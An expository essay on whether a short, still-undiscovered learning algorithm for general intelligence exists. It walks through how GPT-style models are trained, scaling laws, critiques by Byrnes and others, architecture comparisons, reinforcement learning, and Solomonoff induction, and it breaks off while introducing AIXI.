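# Whether a simple algorithm for general intelligence remains undiscovered, and where GPT-style models stand

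## What the question asks and how an answer could be tested

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a computer system that can learn and do the range of intellectual work people can. Most current attempts to build one start from language models, which are programs that learn to predict the next piece of a text. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-4 (2023) set the pattern that most leading systems have since built on. Some researchers think this approach already contains the essential method and that the rest is engineering and expense. Others think that a fairly short procedure for learning almost anything remains undiscovered, and that GPT-style training is not that procedure. Still others doubt that any short procedure could be enough.

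The argument gets muddled easily, partly because "GPT-4" can mean a way of learning, a wiring plan or a finished program.

### The procedure and its product

A learning algorithm is the fixed procedure, written before any training, that turns data or experience into skill. For a language model, the procedure is roughly to have the network guess the next token (a word or part of one) in a stretch of text, measure how wrong the guess was, shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the guess better, and repeat. The weights are the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. The architecture is the fixed pattern of computations that uses those numbers, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 share one called the transformer. The trained model is the architecture with its final weights.

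"Simple algorithm" here means a learning procedure with a short description, not counting the data or the learned weights. GPT-3's training procedure and architecture can be written down in a few pages, although its 175 billion weights fill 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. The line of code that creates a table of weights is about as long for a thousand entries as for a billion, and a random number generator supplies the starting values. The training procedure then derives whatever is useful in the final values from the text. A trained model's size is therefore not evidence that its learning algorithm is complicated. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of what might follow human-level AI, makes a similar distinction by comparing a system's source code to DNA and its memory state to a lifetime of experience.

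The split between architecture and training also has a formal version, which Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, uses against language models. Fix an architecture A, a vocabulary V and a maximum text length L. Together they define a family of possible models,

H(A, V, L) = { p_θ(next token | preceding tokens) : θ ∈ Θ(A) },

where θ stands for one complete setting of the weights and Θ(A) for all the settings the architecture allows. Training moves θ about inside the family and never moves the family's boundary. Only an engineer who edits the architecture, the vocabulary or the length limit can do that. Thomas concludes that some errors stay out of reach however long training runs. The premise is right, but it is not obvious that it carries the conclusion. The family is enormous, and it might already contain models that themselves learn well from what they read. Whether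 it does is an empirical matter.

"Simple" is also imprecise. Nobody has fixed a length at which a description stops being short, and a designer can cheat by writing knowledge of particular subjects into the program. A short program can still take a lot of computation to run and be hard to find. There are 2^1000 different strings of a thousand bits, so a program that fits in a short paragraph could remain undiscovered for a very long time.

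### Three claims, and who holds what

The thesis that a simple algorithm for general intelligence remains undiscovered, with GPT-style models on the wrong side of the line, bundles together three claims:

- a simple algorithm for general intelligence exists;
- nobody has discovered it;
- transformer language models are not it.

The claims that a simple algorithm for general intelligence exists, that transformers are not it, and that it remains undiscovered are more independent than they seem. If no such algorithm exists, then transformers are trivially not it, so showing that language models have deep limits does not support the idea of a hidden simple algorithm. If one does exist and transformers are not it, it could still be in a published paper that nobody has run with enough data and computing power. The standard method for adjusting the weights of neural networks was in roughly that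 position for decades. "Undiscovered" is therefore best read as meaning that nobody has shown the algorithm to work.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who bases his arguments on the human brain, accepts all of these claims. Thomas accepts most of them and holds that progress toward AGI is "theory-limited rather than data- or scale-limited", meaning that an idea is missing. But he does not promise that the idea will be short, and he proposes a set of principles for reasoning about causes rather than a finished algorithm.

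Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, both of Google, take the other side. They wrote in 2023 that the language models of that year had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. *Position* (2026) disagrees with their claim and favours systems of several cooperating agents. It cites the claim alongside a 2022 DeepMind forecast that scaling up data, computing power and model size can produce an agent that is capable at a large number of tasks and quickly learns new ones. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were talking about trained models, but if those models have the most important parts of AGI, then the short procedure that produced them must be good enough to produce those parts.

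Genewein and colleagues offer a theoretical argument that points the same way, but more tentatively. In the mathematical ideal of a general agent, a component that only predicts can in principle handle most of what the agent has to do. Training a very large network to predict internet text looks like a resource-limited approximation of an ideal predictor, and the approximation improves with scale. Adding planning might then produce a general agent. They say these arguments are neither complete nor conclusive, and that today's models do poorly at continual learning, very long inputs and robust planning, among other things.

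*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) makes the most explicit case that there is no such algorithm. Bakshi, a lawyer in New Delhi, lists twenty-three constraints on general intelligence drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics. He argues that they do not reduce to one another, so no single architectural advance can deliver AGI. He works out six of them in depth and offers the other seventeen as candidates. But many of the constraints concern what a capable agent must acquire, or the society it must live in. A newborn child has no grasp of contracts or precedent, and learns about them from people who already understand them, using whatever learning machinery it was born with. Bakshi could therefore be right that no single advance is sufficient for AGI even if a simple algorithm does most of the learning.

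In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) see little support for the related idea that "intelligence" is one underlying property that explains success across tasks. They note that it may be a family of loosely related abilities. That does not settle whether a simple algorithm for general intelligence exists, since one procedure applied to different material could well produce such a family.

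### What researchers expect

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 76% of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. This is the figure people usually quote. AAAI, a large scholarly society in the field, surveyed the wider community alongside a report on the future of AI research, which a panel of 24 researchers wrote between summer 2024 and spring 2025 (AAAI, 2025).

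The survey had 475 respondents, 67% of them mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and 53% were in North America. Corporate laboratories build the largest models, so the sample underrepresents the people closest to those models, who also have the most money at stake in the answer. Respondents could choose their topics. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied systems. If the share answering the AGI questions fell in that range, the 76% figure is based on answers from between 150 and 260 people.

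The 76% figure is also old by the standards of the field. The respondents answered before the results that Genewein and colleagues list in 2026, such as hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that an AI system generated in a single batch, and some of the 76% may have changed their minds. Larger surveys do not help much. O'Donovan and colleagues gathered 4,260 usable responses from AI researchers, but they did so in June and July 2024 and asked about worries and benefits. Another large survey asked when machines would outperform people at every task, which does not tell us what method respondents thought would achieve it. Its median respondent expected this by 2047, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked.

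The doubters' alternatives to scaling matter more for the present question. "Current AI approaches" covers more than language models, so someone in the 76% may be pessimistic about the entire field. Among those who answered AAAI's questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that human-level reasoning would need at least half of its techniques to be symbolic, meaning explicit rules and logic of the kind programmers write by hand. That is close to the opposite of a short algorithm that learns everything from data. Among people who expect a change of paradigm, Sarma and colleagues find that some want modest improvements to the architecture, some want symbolic reasoning joined to neural networks, and others want a more radical departure. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told reporters in early 2025 that human-level AI would not come "by just scaling up LLMs" (Fortune, 2025). He proposes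 a different learned architecture, while the critic Gary Marcus doubts deep learning much more broadly. Both men reject scaling alone, but that does not show that either believes in a simple undiscovered algorithm.

### Half of an addition table

A test would be better than opinion, but very different kinds of learning can give the same score. Addition is an example with numbers small enough to check.

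There are 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99. Three programs receive the same 5,000 pairs, chosen at random, with their sums. The first stores them in a lookup table. The second interpolates the sum of a new pair by averaging the sums of known pairs on opposite sides of it. The third works out the schoolbook rule of adding column by column and carrying. All three score 100% on the 5,000 pairs they have seen.

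The other 5,000 pairs show that the table can't add. If it always guesses 99, the most common sum, it gets about 1% of them right. But a table that treats 38 + 47 and 47 + 38 as one entry will get about half of them right, because about half have their reversed pair in the training set, and a careless tester could mistake that for partial understanding.

The interpolator does far better. For 47 + 38, it might find 46 + 38 = 84 and 48 + 38 = 86 and average them to get 85, the correct answer. Away from the edges of the grid, about 999 in 1,000 unseen pairs lie midway between two known pairs that are within three rows and columns. The interpolator will miss a few cases in the corners, such as 99 + 99, which has no pairs on opposite sides to average, but its score on held-out pairs of this size is almost the same as that of the program that carries.

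The next test is to add two 20-digit numbers. The right answer is at least 20 quintillion, but an average of known sums can never exceed 198. The carrying program applies the same rule to each extra column. That rule has only 200 cases, one for each pair of digits with or without an incoming carry, and 5,000 random examples will almost certainly include all of them. The numbers need to be large because a program that extends its local pattern slightly beyond the examples might still get 101 + 99 right. It also helps to look at the errors as well as the score. A person with a pencil may get a 20-digit sum wrong too, but typically by writing a wrong digit or dropping a carry, while the interpolator misses by seventeen orders of magnitude or more.

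The training data are equally consistent with a rule that adds normally up to 99 and returns 5 for anything larger, so they did not force the right answer on their own. The carrying program succeeds because it treats the third column like the second. That assumption is its inductive bias, which is what a learner assumes before seeing data and decides how it generalises. A program that assumes every problem is a straight-line formula would do nearly as well, since it would find that the sum is one times the first number plus one times the second, though in ordinary computer arithmetic it would lose the last few digits. This program succeeds at addition because its assumption happens to fit the task, and it would fail at multiplication.

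### Five criteria

A pocket calculator would also pass the 20-digit test. Thomas uses it as an example of knowledge without learning, because its knowledge of arithmetic is all built in. It takes more than one kind of evidence to distinguish a general learning algorithm from scaled pattern modelling, which means performance that comes from fitting regularities in very large data and weakens away from that data. A single short algorithm that met all five criteria below would refute the view that none exists, and if GPT-style training were that algorithm, the search would be over. A failure is less conclusive because it might come from too little data, too small a model or a poor harness (the software that manages a model's memory and tools). It counts for more when it persists as all of these improve.

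The obvious criterion is breadth, with the condition that nobody redesigns the algorithm for each new domain. Dhar and colleagues define the generality of a model M as its expected performance over tasks,

E_G(M) = E_{t∼Q}[ f_M(t) ],

where f_M(t) is M's score on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q gives the probability of meeting each task. They warn that the average hides a good deal, since one system may fail only on the hardest tasks and another only on trivial ones. There is a further gap for the present purpose. The formula grades a trained model, and a lookup table with an entry for everything in Q would score a perfect 1. Breadth *without redesign* asks instead whether the same procedure, fed new material from an unrelated field, produces skill there too.

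Sample efficiency is how much data or experience an algorithm needs to reach a given level of skill. François Chollet, an AI researcher, made it the centre of his definition of intelligence. In the addition example, a teacher who chose well could show all 200 cases of the carrying rule in 128 sums, so a learner that needs 5,000 is wasting most of them. It is hard to decide where to start counting, though. A language model may learn a new game from three examples in its prompt, but it has already trained on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes, and people start with whatever evolution gave them.

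The 20-digit sums measured extrapolation beyond the training range. This was easy to measure because the range was known. When a model has trained on much of the internet, nobody can be sure what lies outside its training range, because the web includes both long sums and explanations of carrying.

Forming new concepts is harder to score, because testers have no good measure of it, but I think it is no less telling.

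The carry is a small example. None of the 5,000 training sums shows one, so a program that comes to use carries has introduced a quantity it never observed. Thomas makes this central to his account and defines intelligence as how efficiently a system creates explanatory knowledge. He notes that prehistoric humans surely had general intelligence, although they would fail every test built from present-day jobs and school subjects. The main weakness is in the scoring, because someone has to judge whether a concept is new or a recombination of material in the training data.

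The remaining criterion is cumulative learning, in which new skills build on old ones during use, without a fixed end and without erasing what came before. A learner that can add should pick up long multiplication faster than one that starts from nothing, and should still be able to add afterwards. Standard language models learn in a training phase and then stop. As Thomas notes, the errors they make in use typically don't change their weights.

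## GPT-3 and GPT-4: the algorithm and what was built on it

The algorithm for training a language model is short enough to describe completely. *microgpt* (2026), by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, uses 200 lines of Python to train a very small GPT to make up first names. The program does essentially what GPT-3's did, but at a much smaller scale, which makes the steps easier to follow.

### From text to probabilities

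The program first cuts the text into tokens. Karpathy's microgpt has 27 possible tokens, the letters a to z and a marker for where a name starts and ends. GPT-3 has about 50,000, and a token covers about 0.7 of a word on average. Each token has an arbitrary identifying number, which the program uses to look up a row of learned weights called the token's embedding. An embedding is 16 numbers long in microgpt and 12,288 in GPT-3. The program adds a second learned row for the token's position, because the attention step that comes next does not otherwise account for order.

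Attention is the only step that moves information from one position in the text to another. At each position, the program multiplies the current list of numbers by three learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. It then compares the query at the current position with the key at every position so far, including the current one, and mixes the values according to the results:

s_t = q · k_t / √d

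a_t = exp(s_t) / Σ_u exp(s_u)

output = Σ_t a_t v_t

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products, and d is the number of entries in the query. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing just because the lists are long.

Queries in microgpt have four numbers, so √d is 2. Suppose the query at the second token of a name is (2, 1, 0, 0). The first token's key is (1, 2, 0, 0) and the second token's key is (1, −2, 0, 0). The products of the query and each key add up to 4 and 0, and dividing by √d gives scores of 2 and 0. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(0) is 1, the first token gets a share of 7.39/8.39, or about 0.88, and the second gets about 0.12. If their values are (10, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 10, 0, 0), the output is about (8.8, 1.2, 0, 0). If the first token's score were 4 instead of 2, its share would be about 0.98. Programmers call these shares "attention weights",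 but they are not weights in the usual sense, because the program calculates them afresh for every text.

Several of these comparisons run side by side with their own matrices, four in microgpt and 96 in each layer of GPT-3. A feedforward network then works on each position's list separately. It multiplies the list by a matrix that makes it four times as long, replaces negative numbers with zero (GPT-3 uses a smoother version of this), and multiplies by another matrix to return it to its original length. The attention and feedforward steps each add their output to their input, and together they make up one layer. microgpt has one layer and GPT-3 has 96 in a row. After the last layer, another matrix produces a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the same exponential formula turns those scores into probabilities for the next token.

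### From probabilities to better weights

The training text supplies the correct next token, so the program can measure how badly it did. The measure is the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p over all the tokens, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ_i log p_θ(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1})

Here θ is the complete set of weights and N is the number of tokens. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 27 tokens has a loss of log 27, or about 3.3, and microgpt's loss starts near that value. After 1,000 training steps, each on one name, Karpathy reports a loss of about 2.37, roughly equal to that of a model choosing among 10 or 11 equally likely tokens. The trained model produces names such as "kamon", "karai" and "vialan".

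To lower the loss, the program needs to know how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. Backpropagation gets this for all the weights in one backward pass, by multiplying rates of change along the chain of calculations. In Karpathy's example, L = ab + a, with a = 2 and b = 3. The slope for a is b + 1 = 4, so raising a by 0.001 raises L by about 0.004. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its slope:

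θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

where η sets the size of the step. Both microgpt and GPT-3 use a variant called Adam, which adjusts the step for each weight according to its recent slopes.

The procedure contains no rules specific to nouns, dates or sums. Karpathy claims his file contains the full algorithmic content of a GPT and that "everything else is just efficiency". A count of the weights supports this claim. Each layer has four square matrices for attention and the equivalent of eight more in the feedforward network, so the layers hold 12 × (number of layers) × (embedding length)² weights. For microgpt that gives 3,072 of its 4,192 weights, and for GPT-3 about 174 of its 175 billion. The rest are mostly in the lookup tables and the output matrix. GPT-3 restricts some of its attention steps to nearby tokens, but otherwise the same few lines describe both networks.

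More practical versions are longer. Karpathy's earlier program for medium-sized models has about 600 lines (Willison 2023, *nanoGPT*). A later one implements a complete small ChatGPT-style system, including a web page to talk to it, in around 8,000 lines. Willison writes in *nanochat* that training it takes four hours on eight rented processors and costs about $100, and that training it three times as long makes it slightly better than GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor from 2019. Both programs rely on a large software library for fast arithmetic, which also contains no knowledge of language.

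### What OpenAI published about GPT-3 and GPT-4

GPT-3 is well documented. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, report training its 175 billion weights on 300 billion tokens. The compute follows from these. For each token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition on the forward pass, which makes two operations. The backward pass costs about twice as much, which makes four more. With the exact count of 174.6 billion weights,

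6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ operations.

This excludes the attention comparisons, which typically add less than 10%. A machine doing a million billion operations a second would take ten years. Plain Python like microgpt would take about a billion years, even at a generous ten million operations a second, so "just efficiency" includes a good deal of engineering.

OpenAI's researchers also made choices about the data. They started with 45 terabytes of text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and kept 570 gigabytes, using an automatic filter that favoured pages resembling collections they considered good. They then gave more weight to the sources they thought were better, so training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered less than half of the filtered web text. A line count doesn't include this human judgement, although the researchers were judging quality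 and did not write in rules about any subject.

OpenAI mostly stopped publishing details with GPT-4. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) confirmed that the model was a transformer that accepted images as well as text and had been trained to predict the next token on public and licensed data. After this training, OpenAI adjusted the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. The company did not disclose the number of weights, the compute, the hardware, the make-up of the data or the details of the training method, citing competition and safety. It did report accurately predicting GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

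That prediction is good evidence that the trend from smaller models continued, but weak evidence that scale alone made GPT-4 better than GPT-3. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the improvement came from scale and how much came from better data or changes to the recipe.

### The case that the search is over

A few months before GPT-3, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) how loss falls as language models grow. The loss followed a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute cut it by about the same fraction. They measured an exponent of roughly 0.05, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. These gains are very small for the compute required, but they are very reliable. Brown and colleagues extended the trend by another factor of a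 hundred and found at most a slight departure from it.

A lower loss could have come from fitting quirks of the training text. Brown and colleagues raised this concern and addressed it by testing eight models of different sizes on a wide range of tasks. They put worked examples in the prompt, usually 10 to 100, and left the weights unchanged. On 374 analogy questions from the American college entrance exam, GPT-3 scored 65.2%, while the average applicant had scored 57%. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 71.2% and beat systems trained specifically for the task. Performance generally rose smoothly with model size. GPT-2 had worked in much the same way with 1.5 billion weights. According to the workshop report *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), participants found it remarkable that GPT-3's new abilities came merely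 from a larger model and more data.

The arithmetic results are useful here because we can compare them with the addition table. GPT-3 got 100% of two-digit sums right, 80.2% of three-digit sums, about 25% of four-digit sums and 9 to 10% of five-digit sums. The next largest model, with 13 billion weights, got only about half of the two-digit sums right. A lookup table can't explain GPT-3's results, because the researchers searched the training data for their 2,000 three-digit additions and found only 17. The wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which the researchers took as a sign that GPT-3 was attempting the calculation.

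But GPT-3's accuracy fell too quickly on longer numbers to be explained by a carrying program that occasionally slipped. If it had made independent mistakes at the same rate in every column, 80.2% on three digits would imply about 93% per column, and therefore about 74% on four digits and 69% on five. The real scores were far lower. GPT-3 had learned something more general than a lookup table but less general than the carrying rule. These scores reflect one stage of scaling, as of 2020.

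Two essays drew a broader argument from results like these. In "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), written before GPT-3, the reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton argued that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, general methods that use more computation had repeatedly beaten methods that relied on human knowledge of the subject. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, then argued in "The Scaling Hypothesis" (2020) that a simple, uniform architecture trained on enough varied data will develop increasingly sophisticated abilities, because lowering the loss further requires them.

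A small model can lower its loss on a shop receipt in the training text by getting the spelling and layout right. To predict the total at the bottom reliably, a model has to add up the items. Learning to add hardly lowers the loss, because the total is a small part of the text, but addition is a more general skill than anything the model learned before it. On this view, the last small improvements in prediction require something like understanding.

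The weak point is that training may not find the adding rule. Memorising common totals and guessing plausible ones also lowers the loss, and gradient descent follows local improvements. The scaling hypothesis depends on general rules becoming easier to learn than these shortcuts as models and data grow. GPT-3's arithmetic suggests that this happens to some degree, but a falling loss curve does not guarantee it. The curve measures prediction on text similar to the training text, and it could keep falling while performance on less similar text stayed poor.

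In the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues wrote that scaling up prediction alone was "likely to hit limits". They noted that the loss gives every token the same importance, and that a useful assistant may be better thought of as taking actions toward a goal than as predicting. They suggested learning from human preferences, adding reinforcement learning, and training on images as well as text, all of which the field later did.

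### Byrnes's objections in 2020

Steven Byrnes accepts Sutton's Bitter Lesson but doubts that transformers will lead to AGI. In *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, Byrnes (2020) points out that even if the best method may well be a general one that uses computation, that doesn't mean every such method will solve everything with enough computation. A plain feedforward network is also general in this sense, yet it can't do what a transformer does, however large it is. Byrnes thinks the brain's neocortex also runs a general method of the kind Sutton recommends. The Bitter Lesson is therefore an argument for some simple algorithm, and people on both sides of the dispute about transformers can use it.

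Byrnes said he had very low confidence, and in 2023 he added a warning not to assume he still agreed with most of the post. But his claims about what would go wrong were fairly specific, so they can be checked.

Byrnes started from a theory that the brain understands things by searching its huge stock of generative models for a combination that fits. Each model predicts what would be the case if some idea applied. "Purple" and "jar" combine easily because their predictions are compatible, while those of "stationary" and "dancing" conflict. The search can go on as long as necessary, which is why someone can stare at a photograph for a minute before seeing the camouflaged animal. Byrnes guessed that a transformer learns to imitate this search, but only within the range of its training data, with each layer doing something like one round of it.

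If so, the number of layers should limit how long a transformer can reason, and GPT-3 gets only 96 rounds before it has to produce a token. This objection has held up least well, because a model can write out intermediate steps. Each new token sends it through all the layers again with the earlier steps as input, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning come to 960,000 layer steps. A commenter on the post had already seen GPT-3 answer some questions correctly only when the prompt encouraged it to talk them through.

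Byrnes replied that using the page as a scratchpad would not help a model to develop an idea, pack it into a single unit and then build on that unit. He had a point about the mechanism. Layer 50 can use what layer 49 computed at earlier positions, but not what layer 80 computed there. The upper layers' results get back to the bottom only through the token the model writes, and one token out of 50,000 carries at most about 16 bits. But thousands of tokens can carry a lot, and since late 2024 laboratories have trained models that get better results by writing more before they answer. Byrnes had listed improvement with a longer search as the first advantage of the brain's method.

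He put most emphasis on learning new concepts, such as quantum capacitance from electronics. He thought a future GPT would be able to use the term properly after reading many texts that used it, but probably not after reading one good explanation in its training data. He was even more doubtful that it could invent the concept. He granted that a model could respond quickly and flexibly to new ideas in its prompt. But its weights would not change, and he thought this ability would take it at most a couple of steps beyond the concepts people already use.

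The points about efficiency and fixed weights still hold, and Brown and colleagues themselves listed poor sample efficiency among GPT-3's limitations. The limit of a couple of steps looks too low given the mathematical manuscripts Genewein and colleagues list, unless nearly all of that work is very close to published mathematics. But the leading systems of 2026 have had much training besides next-token prediction, so their successes do not show that a bigger GPT-3 would have achieved the same.

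Byrnes also argued that any one architecture will be hopelessly slow at some kinds of processing. For example, engineers programmed AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, to plan with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible continuations of the game. Byrnes guessed that a neural network imitating this search internally might be a million times less efficient. Today's models get around much of this problem by writing a program and having a computer run it, but that does not help if the model needs the slow kind of processing to come up with the idea for the program.

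One commenter bet that the first AGI would include a module very like GPT with other machinery around it. Byrnes replied that new algorithms sometimes replace old ones entirely, and gave the example of GPT-3, which contains no LSTM.

### How much of the credit belongs to the transformer

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary. LSTMs were a standard choice for language before the transformer appeared in 2017. Both learn by gradient descent on the same loss, so comparing them shows how much the architecture contributed.

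Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) made the comparison in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, as part of a study of which algorithms had made language-model training more efficient. An earlier analysis had estimated that better algorithms made it 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues express an improvement as a function f(C) of the compute C, such that the new method needs only C/f(C) to match what the old method achieves with C. If f is constant, the improvement saves the same proportion of compute at any scale, and if f grows with C, it saves a larger proportion at larger scales.

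Most of the improvements they tested gave small gains that stayed roughly constant as compute increased. They took a modern transformer and put back early versions of several components, such as the method for encoding positions. With more compute, this "retro" transformer's loss fell at nearly the same rate as the modern one's, while the LSTM's fell more slowly. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. At 2017 compute levels, they estimate a factor of 77.

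Gundlach and colleagues extend these curves to 2023 compute levels and account for a total gain of 3,360 times over the LSTM. The switch to the transformer provides a factor of 352. A further factor of 3.7 comes from correcting a mistake in the early scaling laws, which had led developers to put too much of their compute into larger models and too little into more data. DeepMind researchers found the error in 2022. Their balance, known as Chinchilla after the model they trained with it, is about 20 training tokens per weight, while GPT-3 had fewer than two. Together, the two factors multiply to about 1,300, or 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

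The estimate of 352 is less believable than the direction of the result. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million weights, about 6,000 times fewer than GPT-3, and the estimate assumes that lines fitted to tiny models stay straight over many orders of magnitude. Some earlier studies also found that changing the architecture hardly affected the rate of improvement.

People who think a simple algorithm remains undiscovered can take some encouragement from this, since architecture made a large difference at least once and might again. A better algorithm might also look unimpressive at first, because an advantage that grows with scale is smallest in the small experiments where people try out new ideas. But the same study also gives them a reason for pessimism, because the changes to the transformer since 2017 that it tested mostly saved a constant factor. A great deal of work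 by many people seems to have produced nothing close to the original jump.

Some later architectures do nearly as well as transformers without using attention. Albert Gu and Tri Dao reported in *Mamba* (2023) that their network, which like the LSTM carries forward a summary of fixed size, matched transformers with twice as many weights. Bo Peng and colleagues trained a similar design, RWKV, with up to 14 billion weights and reported that it performed on par with transformers of similar size. Both designs avoid much of the LSTM's slowness in training because computers can process a whole training text in parallel instead of token by token.

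These networks tend to do worse when a task requires copying or looking up details from a long prompt. A summary with room for a million bits cannot reproduce an arbitrary text of two million bits, while a transformer keeps the keys and values for every token. Developers have responded by mixing the two kinds of layer. So attention is useful, but it does not seem to be the one ingredient that made large language models possible. If GPT-style training is the simple algorithm, that algorithm is probably broader than the transformer, such as using gradient descent to train a network to predict the next token, with any architecture that keeps improving as the network grows.

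### What reinforcement learning and harnesses add

The leading models of 2025 and 2026 begin with the same kind of pretraining. Developers then train them with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, published a clear description of the method in January 2025, a few months after OpenAI released its first model of this kind. In this method, the model attempts a problem several times and writes out its reasoning each time. A program checks the final answers, and training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the others less likely.

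Suppose it makes eight attempts and two are correct. With one point for a correct answer, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. A basic version of the method moves the weights in the direction

(R − R̄) ∇ log p_θ(attempt | problem)

where R is the score of the attempt and R̄ is the average. Pretraining moves them in the direction ∇ log p_θ(next token | text). The probability of an attempt is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so both methods adjust the same quantity through the same network by backpropagation. The differences are that the model now writes the text itself and that a score decides how strongly, and in which direction, to push.

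This kind of training works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the weights do not change. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has less than a 1% chance of at least one success in a batch of eight. A network with random weights would practically never write a correct proof, so pretraining is needed to produce the first successes.

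The dependence on checkable answers may also explain why the gains have been uneven. In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) argue that language models reason in real depth only in fields like mathematics and coding, because people have already given these fields rigorous abstractions. They propose supplying other fields with explicit abstractions, such as formal logic or networks of linked facts, and training small specialist models on them. That would be a move away from a single general algorithm. But mathematics and coding are also fields where a computer can mark answers automatically, so the success of reinforcement learning there would produce the same pattern. Results from a field with well-organised concepts but no automatic marking, perhaps parts of law, would help to separate the two explanations.

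Tools and harnesses add capability without changing the weights. When a model writes a command in an agreed format, the harness runs it and puts the result in the prompt. The harness may also save notes, start several copies of the model or have one copy check another's work. A calculator can make five-digit addition reliable this way, but the correct sums are then no longer evidence of what the model has learned. The same applies when a harness contains a good plan for the task, since a person may have written the plan.

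The laboratories stopped relying on next-token prediction alone years ago, but later systems still use the same algorithm in the broader sense of gradient descent on a large, uniform network, with a short formula for what counts as better. Reinforcement learning adds a second formula and not much code. The success of a 2026 system would support the claim about this broader algorithm but would not show that GPT-3's training had been sufficient.

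The harder problem for the broader claim is that reinforcement learning needs tasks and a way of grading them, which developers have to create for each new field. The learning procedure stays the same, but if every new skill requires people to build new exercises, some of the generality comes from those people.

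## Solomonoff induction and AIXI: a short algorithm that cannot be run

In the 1960s, the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a learning procedure that needs no hand-built exercises and no redesign for new subjects. It predicts the next symbol of a sequence by considering every computer program that could have produced the symbols so far. A GPT also gives probabilities for the next symbol. Unlike a GPT, Solomonoff's method has been proven to learn any pattern a computer can generate, but no computer can carry it out.

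### Every program as a hypothesis

The method needs a measure of simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it:

K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

Here U is a universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program, and ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Changing the programming language changes K by at most a constant, because adding a fixed translator to a program lets it run on a different machine. For short strings, that constant can be larger than everything else in the comparison.

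Solomonoff's prior gives each string x the probability

M(x) = Σ_{p : U(p) = x*} 2^(−ℓ(p))

The sum runs over the programs whose output begins with x, and the asterisk stands for any continuation. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. Someone who fed coin flips into the machine as its program would get an output starting with x with exactly this probability. To predict the next bit, divide the prior for the longer string by the prior for the string so far:

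M(next bit | x) = M(x followed by that bit) / M(x)

Suppose the sequence so far is 0101 and only two programs remain. One is 5 bits long and alternates between 0 and 1 forever. The other is 10 bits long and prints 0101 followed by ones. Their weights are 1/32 and 1/1,024, a ratio of 32 to 1, so the next bit is 0 with probability 32/33, or about 97%. If the next bit is 1 instead, the shorter program is eliminated and the longer one gets all the weight. A full calculation would include infinitely many other programs, although *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024) notes that the shortest program usually contributes most of the sum.

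Solomonoff induction's inductive bias, the assumption that the world follows short programs, would also settle the problem with the addition table. A rule with an exception for numbers above 99 takes extra bits to write down, so it gets less weight than ordinary addition.

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives the bound that makes the method remarkable. If some computable source μ generates the data, possibly with randomness, then apart from a small constant

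Σ_t E[ (M(0 | earlier bits) − μ(0 | earlier bits))² ] ≤ ½ ln 2 · K(μ)

where E is the average over the sequences that μ might produce. The left side adds up the squared errors of infinitely many predictions, and the right side is finite, so the errors must shrink toward zero. For a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total is at most about 347.

When the source has no randomness, this works because the number of mistakes is limited. If the true program is N bits long, it starts with weight 2^(−N) and keeps that weight, because the data never contradict it. Each time the method favours the wrong bit, the total remaining weight falls by at least half. The total starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 2^(−N), so this can happen at most N times. The bound doesn't determine when the mistakes occur, though. A sequence of a million zeros followed by ones has a short program, but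 the method will still be wrong when the ones begin.

### From prediction to action

Hutter extended the idea to an agent that acts, which he named AIXI. At each step k the agent takes an action a_k and receives a percept e_k, which contains an observation and a reward r_k. AIXI chooses

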